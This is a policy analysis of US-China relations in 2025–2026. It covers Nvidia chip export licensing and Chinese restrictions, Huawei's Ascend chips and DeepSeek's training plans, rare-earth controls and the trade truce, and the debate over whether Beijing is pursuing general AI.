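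On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. The regulator was worried that someone could track the chips or turn them off remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to control them remotely. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, but it could still discourage companies from buying the chips.

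The authorities soon went further and, by 12 August, had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Nvidia said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, that some Chinese customers now had American licences but that it had not shipped any H20s under them. Washington was also an obstacle, since it wanted 15% of the revenue and had not yet issued a rule for collecting it.

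By December Chinese officials had gone from discouraging use of the H20 to banning the country's top technology firms from using it, according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in its first quarter, before the American ban took full effect, but about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October, after Washington lifted that ban.

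### The H200: approvals and deliveries

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20, with the US government taking 25%. Within two days, ByteDance and Alibaba had asked Nvidia about large orders, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025). Chinese regulators called in the big internet companies and asked how many H200s they needed and what for. One proposal before the regulators would have made companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips to H200s.

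Nvidia told Chinese clients that it hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February 2026, as Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported. By May, about ten companies had American clearance, but none had received a chip.

American terms caused part of the delay. Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it shipped to customers in the United States, and each chip had to enter the United States for testing and face a 25% tariff there, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The Chinese buyers wanted the deal. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told members of Congress that Alibaba and ByteDance had suggested edits to the proposed conditions early in 2026 and that he had presented their position to American agencies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese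 tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026).

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees American export controls, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. That month Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities to train models. In August Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the Chinese government had "restricted" some H200 sales.

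Licence records released with the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) show how many Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips Washington approved for export to China. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* gives the exact total and notes that the records list the approved orders as "not shipped". The best account of what happened at the Chinese border is CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from early November 2026 that relies on unnamed sources.

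| Stage | Chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers sought US permission, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Washington approved, same period | 879,868 | Mathur |
| Beijing's reported ceiling for H200s, July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | CNA |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | CNA |
| H200s obtained by several large internet firms | About 10,000 each | CNA |

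The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. A year earlier, an eight-chip H200 server sold in China for roughly $300,000, or about $37,500 per chip. Even at half that price, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 130,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, buyers outside China owned it, or it was smaller than Reuters' sources believed.

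Bessent gave another explanation on 20 November, a "paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese government would approve few orders, but the companies wanted more chips than this suggests. Tencent alone had American approval for 150,000.

By then the American side had stopped the trade. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, and gave no reason. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned days earlier after reports of a relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies that she was a spy. Pressure in Washington is therefore the most likely cause of the halt,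 although Beijing's restrictions had left Nvidia with less business to lose.

### Why a state short of compute turns chips away

Chinese officials want to guarantee customers for domestic chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a general pattern in which China restricts foreign firms' access to its market as its own firms become more capable. Chipmakers need customers not only for revenue but also because engineers find faults in a chip and its software by running large jobs on it. Most AI developers learned on Nvidia's software, and few would take the trouble to switch if they could freely buy H200s.

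This argument was weaker in 2026 than it looks. Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand, so it would have sold its output anyway, and imports would have filled the shortage. Officials may have cared more about developers' habits and about assuring investors that Huawei would still have a market once it could supply one. The reported instructions of July 2026 fit this reading. The government wanted firms to use Chinese chips first for inference (running finished models) and to save H200s for training, where domestic chips were weakest.

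Chinese officials also fear dependence on American technology, and American officials have given them reason to. Lutnick said on television in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to it. Huang has argued for years that sales would keep China reliant on American products. The investor Louis-Vincent Gave, quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), compared this approach to a drug dealer's. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the approach cannot work, because China will build its own chip industry anyway and imports would only help China in the meantime.

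Supply has also been unreliable. Between April 2025 and November 2026 the US government blocked the H20, released it, and then allowed sales of the better H200, which Nvidia stopped shipping within a year. A Chinese company that planned its data centres around the H200 would now be looking for a replacement.

The fear of hidden controls is harder to assess. The official report in China Daily, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), notes that the regulator published its complaint while American lawmakers were calling for tracking functions in exported chips. In March 2026 a House committee advanced the Chip Security Act, which would require the Commerce Department to set up "chip security mechanisms". One supporter described these as location verification (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*). In December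 Huang told senators that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported this in *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

The worry about tracking has some basis, but there is still no public evidence that anyone can switch off an H20 remotely. A government convinced of this would be unlikely to have let leading internet companies install 10,000 H200s each. Security fears can explain the strict guidance on government and military work, but the limits on commercial buyers look more like industrial policy.

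### Huawei's chips and the limits on making them

Huawei makes China's most powerful widely used AI chips, the Ascend series. *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026) gives specifications for the two versions of the Ascend 950 that Huawei sells. The 950DT, intended for training, has 144 gigabytes of memory that can move 4 terabytes of data a second. Nvidia's H200, on sale since 2024, has about the same amount of memory and moves 4.8 terabytes a second. The 950PR, intended mainly for inference, does up to 1,784 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. It therefore rates about 7,100 on the American measure of total processing performance, less than half the H200's rating.

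Huawei makes up for its weak chips by linking hundreds of thousands of them into clusters, drawing on its experience in telecoms networks. It says these clusters approach the performance of leading American hardware. Huawei plans two more AI chips for 2027 and others for 2028 and 2029, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times in November 2026. The new chips will still trail Nvidia's best, according to specifications published by Huawei and Nvidia.

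Quantity is the more serious problem. Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than customers wanted. Many of them went into one of China's largest data centres, in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger centre has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

Two American-led restrictions keep China's chip output low. The first stops Chinese factories from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, so they use older ones that need more steps and produce more faulty chips. Huawei, which is on the American blacklist, faces even stricter limits on chipmaking tools. The second, which Washington imposed in December 2024, limits sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that sit beside the processor and feed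 it data. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it. Huawei designed its own memory for the Ascend 950, which removes one foreign supplier but gives Chinese factories another difficult part to make.

Estimates of how far China trails depend on what is being compared. The Wall Street Journal puts China at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. Bessent said "many years", though as a defender of American policy he had an interest in saying so. The gap between finished products is smaller. In November 2026 no Chinese chip had matched the H200, which puts Chinese designers at least two years behind. Better design and networking can narrow that gap, but they do little to help a factory that lacks the machines to make advanced chips.

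### DeepSeek's move to Huawei

DeepSeek is the main test of whether Chinese chips can train a leading model. On 24 April 2026 it released a preview of its V4 model, which was adapted to run on Huawei chips. Huawei said at the time that its chips had done part of the training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. In June the Shenzhen city government announced that a Huawei-led team had used about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek's largest model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training adjusts a model that already exists and usually takes far less computing than pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

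DeepSeek now reportedly plans to pre-train its next model, V5, on Huawei chips as well. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the Chinese financial news service STAR Market Daily reported the plan on 3 November, citing several people in the industry. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the Ascend 950 as the core hardware and expects full training in 2027. Later in November, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that DeepSeek had already been training V5 on Ascend chips. Both accounts can be right if DeepSeek is doing smaller runs before the main one. DeepSeek has not confirmed either.

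A successful V5 would show that one very capable team can train a leading model on domestic chips, but China might still not have enough of those chips for everyone else.

### The cost to companies, and how they avoided it

By the end of October 2026 the price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China had tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000). Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, suspended new subscriptions shortly after releasing Kimi K3 in July, and apologised in October for limiting use of an update. In mid-November DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read, because it was moving computing power to training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that a shortage of computing power was one reason research had repeatedly slowed over the past year.

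American controls caused much of this shortage, but Beijing made it worse. A stockpile of 600,000 H200s would have nearly twice the total processing performance of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs. If the stockpile in Hong Kong is that large, the government was holding back more computing power than Huawei planned to produce all year.

The companies looked for other ways to get Nvidia hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker graphics cards that American rules still allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. The top labs kept using Nvidia chips to build their flagship models, especially early in training, and many rented them in Malaysia and Indonesia until the American rule of November 2026. Some are now considering using data centres in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious link to China.

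Others bought smuggled chips. China has several large computing clusters built with smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's banned Blackwell generation, according to the Wall Street Journal. Since 2024, American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, reports that in early December 2026 Huang admitted to Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting any.

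Researchers have also found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest training on Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Such patterns can identify the type of chip but not the country it was in, so they are consistent with renting chips abroad as well as with using smuggled ones.

Even some state institutions did not follow the policy. Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers and found that elite universities and bodies affiliated with the military had sought H200s on the grey market. In October 2026 a university with close ties to the army bought some, despite being on an American blacklist. Even if Chinese security officials believed that Nvidia chips endangered sensitive work, some institutions doing that work still wanted them.

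### Independence without restraint

The Chinese government knowingly let its best AI companies work with less computing power than they could have had. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that China puts AI supremacy above everything else, and it suggests that the government will sometimes give up a year or two of faster progress for self-reliance.

China's reluctance to buy Nvidia chips is poor evidence that Beijing would slow AI for safety. None of the reported reasons for the restrictions concerned the dangers of AI. When officials let H200s in, they reserved them for training, which a government worried about more capable models would restrict first. According to CNA, they also objected when Washington closed the overseas route, calling the November rule "economic coercion". Beijing was willing to have Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in Malaysia while it held up the same chips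 in Hong Kong. It wanted the computing power, as long as China's own data centres did not depend on an American supplier.

American negotiators would therefore gain little by offering more H200s in exchange for limits on AI. Newer chips or chipmaking machines might be worth more to Beijing, but Washington has refused to sell them.

The dispute over the H20 also affects how anyone could enforce limits on AI. Some proposals for verifying an AI agreement rely on chips that report their location or stop working without authorisation, and Chinese regulators have already treated both functions as security threats. If Chinese labs move to Huawei's chips, American officials will not be able to count the chips or cut off the supply through an American company, and checking a limit on training will depend on what Beijing lets inspectors see.

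## Tariffs, rare earths and the trade truce

The United States also depends on China, mainly for minerals and the magnets made from them. In 2025 the Chinese government used that dependence to get American officials to withdraw restrictions they had just imposed. A truce has held since then and now runs to 10 January 2027. The truce is the best evidence so far of how Beijing behaves when it has leverage.

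### How Beijing describes tariffs

The fullest official statement is *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations*, a white paper published by China's State Council Information Office on 9 April 2025. In the preface, the office complains that the US has put tariffs on more than $500 billion of Chinese exports since 2018. It adds that the US has also pursued policies aimed at "containing and suppressing China". The white paper therefore presents tariffs and containment as related but not quite identical forms of American hostility.

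A later chapter covers tariffs and export controls together, under the heading of unilateralism and protectionism, but accuses the US of different things in each case. It argues that tariffs break world trade rules, cost American importers money and have failed to shrink the US trade deficit. It says the US used tariffs on steel and aluminium as leverage in bargaining with trading partners, and eased them for Canada, Mexico and South Korea once it got what it wanted. It describes export controls on chips and AI models as an attempt to hold back developing countries, including China, by depriving them of "the right to achieve technological advancement".

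Chinese officials still make roughly this distinction. When Washington proposed new tariffs in November 2026, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong accused it of protectionism and of politicising normal competition, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026). Xinhua did not report any accusation of containment.

The white paper also argues, less convincingly, that export controls are to blame for China's failure to import more from the US. It says the chip rule of October 2022 cut imports of American semiconductors by 23% that year, but the rule was in force for less than three months of 2022. By the white paper's own account, China's promises to buy American goods under the 2020 trade deal had already expired at the end of 2021.

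### Tariffs and minerals, spring 2025

In February and March 2025 the Trump administration imposed tariffs totalling 20% on all Chinese goods, citing the trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. In April it added a "reciprocal" tariff of 34%, then another 50%. China retaliated, and within days the American rate reached 145% and the Chinese rate 125%.

China could not win a contest fought only with tariffs, because it had far fewer imports to tax. In 2024 it sold the United States almost four times as much as it bought, according to the trade figures in the white paper. But it could restrict mineral exports. In mid-2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and it later added antimony and some graphite. In December 2024, in response to new American chip controls, it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the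 United States. The ban caused shortages there, but some companies got supplies through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025).

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced the reciprocal tariffs, China began requiring licences for seven rare earths. Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the strong permanent magnets in electric motors, missiles and hard drives. China refines about 91% of the world's magnet rare earths and makes 94% of its permanent magnets, according to figures from the bank ING and the International Energy Agency in Freedom Bunker's *Pentagon Quietly Tells Contractors Chinese Minerals Are Still Welcome* (2026). Its share of mining is only about 60%, but new mines elsewhere do little good if the ore still has to go to China for processing.

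Under the April rules, an exporter had to tell the Commerce Ministry who would end up using the material and for what. The ministry then had up to 45 working days, about nine weeks, to decide. The rules covered sales to every country, so European and Japanese manufacturers had to wait too. Many factories kept only small stocks of magnets, and a carmaker cannot finish a car without them. In May, Ford shut its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week because it had run short of magnets.

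Licensing also gave Chinese officials more control than a ban would have. They could slow approvals without announcing anything, speed them up as a reward, and learn which foreign companies depended on which materials.

The two governments cut most of the new tariffs in May, but American officials soon complained that China was holding back rare-earth export licences. They stopped American companies from selling chip-design software to China, then lifted the ban in July as rare-earth exports resumed. The United States had given up a technology control, though one only weeks old, to get minerals.

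### September and October 2025

On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it. Previously, a blacklisted firm could often keep buying American goods through a subsidiary that was not listed.

China announced much broader rare-earth controls on 9 October. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to sell one another certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Chinese officials would generally refuse sales to foreign armed forces and, much like the new American rule, to half-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. They would judge applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. Beijing has long objected to Washington's claim to regulate trade between other countries, but it was now claiming the same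 power, including over materials for AI research.

The Chinese rules were so detailed that officials had probably spent more than ten days preparing them. The American rule may have affected the timing of China's announcement more than the content of the rules. Trump responded by threatening an additional 100% tariff.

### What the truce suspended

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to scale back their trade measures. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the US suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year and took ten percentage points off the fentanyl tariffs. China suspended the October controls worldwide, promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year until 2028, and agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies. The US also dropped the threatened 100%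 tariff.

The White House exaggerated when it claimed that China would issue "general licenses" for American users, amounting to the "de facto removal" of every mineral control since 2023. Exporters still needed government approval, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* pointed out that November, so Beijing could tighten supplies again. The American chip controls of 2022 to 2024 also stayed in place, and the White House's list of terms included no limit on AI by either country.

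Beijing kept to the main terms of the truce even after the US Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's tariffs in February 2026, which removed much of the pressure on China. But in June it took some smaller steps against American companies, adding ten to its export control list and restricting 46 from government procurement, according to *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026).

On 23 September 2026 Bessent announced that the truce would last two months past its original end date of 10 November. He said China was on course with soybeans but behind on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

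The two governments also worked on a plan for each to cut tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods. China's cuts would cover goods including farm products, medical equipment and raw materials, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). On 2024 figures, $30 billion is about a fifth of what the US sells to China, but only about 5% of what China sells to the US. By late November the cuts had not taken effect. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, asked in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* how the two sides could discuss a broader deal if they could not deliver this one.

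### The gallium deadline of November 2026

China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end on 27 November 2026. Eleven days before that, Washington released its rule on chips rented abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse, but on 24 November the Commerce Ministry extended it to 27 January 2027.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under the ministry, described the extended suspension as "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*. He was firmer in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), saying that China was being patient while American agencies worked out what they wanted, but still had many options. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing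 was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. Xi also has a domestic reason to avoid a fight, since a Party congress in 2027 will decide whether he gets a fourth term.

In early December 2026 the main restrictions stood as follows.

| Restriction | Status |
|---|---|
| US chip controls, 2022–2024 | In force |
| US rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, September 2025 | Suspended under the truce |
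| China's licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | In force, with general licences promised for American users |
| China's wider rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Suspended to 27 January 2027, but exporters still need licences |
| China's ban on dual-use goods for the US military | In force |

The day after the gallium decision, Washington proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity and warned that the rate could rise to 40% if talks collapsed. China had earlier indicated that it would accept a rate of about 20%, according to Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat*. The US exempted the goods in the $30 billion plan. He Yadong reserved China's right to respond but urged Washington to put the plan into effect soon.

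### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, may test this restraint. It would ban the sale to anyone in China of immersion lithography machines, the older circuit-printing tools that Chinese factories can still buy. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, relies on these machines to make advanced chips, and no Chinese company is known to make an equivalent in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

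The bill would also have officials presume against licences to supply the factories of five named Chinese firms, including SMIC and Huawei. The Netherlands and Japan, where the main foreign toolmakers are based, would have 150 days to adopt matching rules before the US applied its own rules to their companies. The original bill would have banned foreign toolmakers from servicing restricted machines already in China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that lawmakers have softened that part, so the companies would need American permission instead.

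On 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century. Two other chip bills are attached to the package, one of which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. In July Beijing denounced the plan to attach all three.

Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act was likely to be "a pretty big red line" for China. The act would affect China's ability to make chips at home, which is the purpose of self-reliance, whereas the November rule affected chips that Chinese companies rented. It would also be harder to remove through negotiation. Beijing relies heavily on settling disputes with Trump in person, but according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, no future president could undo the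 act's controls alone.

### What Beijing may have learned about bargaining over AI

Chinese leaders could conclude that retaliation brings relief without their having to accept limits on AI. The software ban and the subsidiaries rule both support this. Washington also became more cautious for a time. ChinaTalk noted in June 2026 that the US had not substantially updated its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since December 2024, after updating them every year under Biden. Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump put off tougher chip limits and told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there."

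China's leverage should last for years. The International Energy Agency expects the magnet projects announced outside China to meet well under 20% of demand outside China even in 2035, according to Freedom Bunker. The Pentagon has privately told contractors that it will still waive its ban on Chinese minerals in urgent cases. China is also extending its export controls to other technologies in which it leads. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need licences to sell some humanoid robots and related software, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns*.

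But retaliation has achieved less than this suggests. It reversed new American measures but did not change the main chip controls. The threat of more retaliation did not prevent the November rule or stop the MATCH Act from advancing. Other pressures, including Nvidia's lobbying and Trump's wish to sell more soybeans, pushed Washington towards concessions.

The other possible lesson is that countries that depend on each other can make deals and keep them. China has bought the soybeans it promised, both sides have kept their harshest measures suspended, and Beijing did not retaliate in November when it could easily have done so. This record does not fit well with Yu's judgement that China will concede nothing to what it sees as containment, unless Chinese leaders consider tariffs a separate matter, as the white paper suggests they may.

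The evidence is stronger for the first lesson. In 2025 Chinese officials found they could win relief by threatening mineral supplies and buying farm goods, so they now have little reason to offer to limit AI in exchange for chips. The truce does not show that they would refuse such an exchange, because its published terms did not include one.

The truce has also been easy to keep because its terms are simple to check and quick to reverse. Customs officers can see whether goods are moving, and either government can restore a tariff or an export ban if the other cheats. Limits on training AI models would be harder to verify, and a country that slowed down for a year while its rival secretly continued could not recover the lost time. An agreement to share information about AI accidents would be closer to the trade truce.

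## The AI Plus plan and the dispute over whether China is racing to general AI

Chinese leaders would give up little by agreeing to limits on general AI (AGI) if they weren't trying to build it. AI Plus, their main AI policy since August 2025, promotes the use of AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. Some American specialists think the plan is a fair guide to what Beijing wants. Others suspect that China would be pursuing AGI as hard as American companies are if it had the chips and the money.

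### What the plan asks for

China's cabinet, the State Council, released the AI Plus plan on 26 August 2025. It covers science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. Its main targets are for adoption. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The State Council did not say whether this rate is a share of people, firms or products, so officials will have a lot of freedom to decide whether they have met the targets.

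Most of the instructions are practical. Ministries are to build sites where companies can test AI applications before using them widely, and to tolerate some failures. Universities may give students course credit for open-source work. The State Council also worries about jobs, and wants resources for innovation to go to fields likely to create them.

The plan does not mention AGI. According to the South China Morning Post, the plan stops short of pursuing AGI, but its emphasis on foundational capabilities suggests ambitions well beyond immediate applications. The State Council asks for new model architectures, more efficient training methods, better domestic chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. A government would want all of these if it were trying to build AGI, but also if it expected millions of phones and factories to run AI agents.

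### Carrying out the plan in 2026

Premier Li Qiang devoted a State Council study session to AI Plus in February 2026. He asked for large-scale commercial use and better large models, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet. In March the government's annual work report included AI Plus for the third year running. People's Daily's *'AI milk tea' a taste of new smart economy* (2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and other companies have spent tens of billions of yuan subsidising AI services for consumers. It describes customers queuing in Hangzhou to order drinks through an AI assistant.

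The emphasis has varied from one cabinet meeting to the next. On 29 June ministers called for faster construction of very large computing clusters and for support for companies' basic research and "frontier exploration", according to 吳, in *李強主持召開國務院常務會議 聽取AI發展情況匯報 研究外貿形勢*. On 16 October they wanted practical applications to drive innovation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026). Pan Helin, an economist who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, defended the October position to National Business Daily. Pan argued that China should not fixate on pure theory or on competing over model size, because its advantages are its complete range of industries and its engineers. Pan said factories should come first, then connected cars, because both produce data that developers can use to improve the technology.

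The industry ministry reported in early December that more than 30% of manufacturers above a minimum size use AI and that the core AI industry is worth over 1.2 trillion yuan, about $180 billion (Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026)). High costs and the variety of factories' needs are slowing adoption. In July the ministry had already reported a rate above 30% for a slightly different group, large and medium-sized enterprises (Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026)), so it is hard to tell how fast adoption is rising. Neither adoption rate covers the devices and agents in the 2027 target.

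### Two readings of Beijing's aims

In May 2026, before Trump's visit to Beijing, the Los Angeles Times asked several American specialists what China was trying to do with AI. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said the Chinese see several races, rather than the single one Americans see, and are concentrating on spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of the economy. Jake Sullivan, the former Biden adviser, said Chinese officials were "not as AGI-pilled" as Americans, meaning less convinced that AGI is near and will change everything. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said many Americans in the field find this hard to believe because they are so sure of AGI's importance, and wonder whether China has a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

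Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the 2024 talks with China, doubts that Chinese officials are uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. He says China is behind because it lacks computing power, not by choice. Chinese technologists had been impressed by Anthropic's Mythos model "to the point of despair", and some had said they might never catch up.

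The two sides partly answer different questions. Kennedy and Sullivan describe what the government aims for, while Remler explains why China is behind. Both sides could be right if the government prefers adoption and the companies would build AGI if they could. Sheehan seems to allow for this, and adds that Chinese companies are short of money as well as chips.

The difference still matters for diplomacy because, if Remler is right, a Chinese official who professes little interest in AGI may be preparing to ask for special treatment. The Los Angeles Times cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration. American officials came to believe that the resulting agreements had put American companies at a disadvantage.

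### A phrase with two meanings

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) makes a stronger case that China wants AGI. It presents adoption and frontier research as parts of one state strategy. The city of Beijing and the science ministry backed an institute for general AI in 2020, and by 2025 Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai all had programmes with general AI in their names.

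Much of the dispute depends on how *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) is translated, since it can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, as opposed to a system built for one task. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, finds that local governments use the term almost interchangeably with ordinary AI when promising the usual data centres and applications. The Politburo used it in 2023, and the People's Daily later explained it by contrast with specialised AI, which Chan takes as a sign that the leaders meant something more modest than AGI. But the newspaper also called it "strong AI" and described systems that generalise as people do and solve unfamiliar problems creatively, which is fairly close to the American idea of AGI.

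Chan and the Jamestown Foundation also quote the same line on general AI from China's 2017 AI plan, which Chan considers a passing mention and the Jamestown Foundation treats as the start of a national goal. Budgets are more informative than the line's wording, which can't settle the dispute. When the industry ministry made general AI a focus of one funding round, the projects aimed for data centres with just 1,024 processors by 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*. The same round also covered humanoid robots and the metaverse.

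The Jamestown Foundation also counts the AI Plus targets for agents as "applied AGI", a standard so broad that almost any government promoting chatbots would be pursuing AGI.

### What the laboratories say

Leaders of Chinese AI companies are much more open about wanting AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, called it "our destination" in 2024. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI would pass human intelligence and then improve itself. Robin Li of Baidu was more doubtful, saying that the best AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. Censors have let these statements circulate, so AGI is evidently not a forbidden subject.

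The term "AGI" may mean less to Chinese labs than to Americans. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Alvin Graylin found that Chinese labs generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026).

Leaders of Chinese AI companies are also frank about their disadvantages. At a summit on AGI in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. Lin said that serving existing customers used most of Alibaba's computing resources, while OpenAI could devote a massive amount to research (Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US*). Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from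 OpenAI to Tencent, was more hopeful and thought China could catch up in three to five years, although it lacked advanced chipmaking machines (The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*).

These speakers had a reason to sound gloomy. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reports that the Chinese government was then deciding whether to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and that one analyst suggested the speakers were lobbying for permission. But Williams reports that Liang had made the same complaint in 2024, when he told an interviewer that money had never been the problem for DeepSeek, but chip bans were.

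### Di Dongsheng's case for cheap AI

Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University who often talks to officials at the planning and foreign ministries, has set out how China could win without reaching AGI first. His September 2025 essay, *China's AI Strategy*, compares American labs to Daoists seeking immortality. The labs, he says, expect a general model to reach sudden enlightenment and outdo experts in every field. Di thinks AI may keep approaching this point without ever reaching it, and that investors will eventually notice. He expects the American AI bubble to burst then, probably before 2030.

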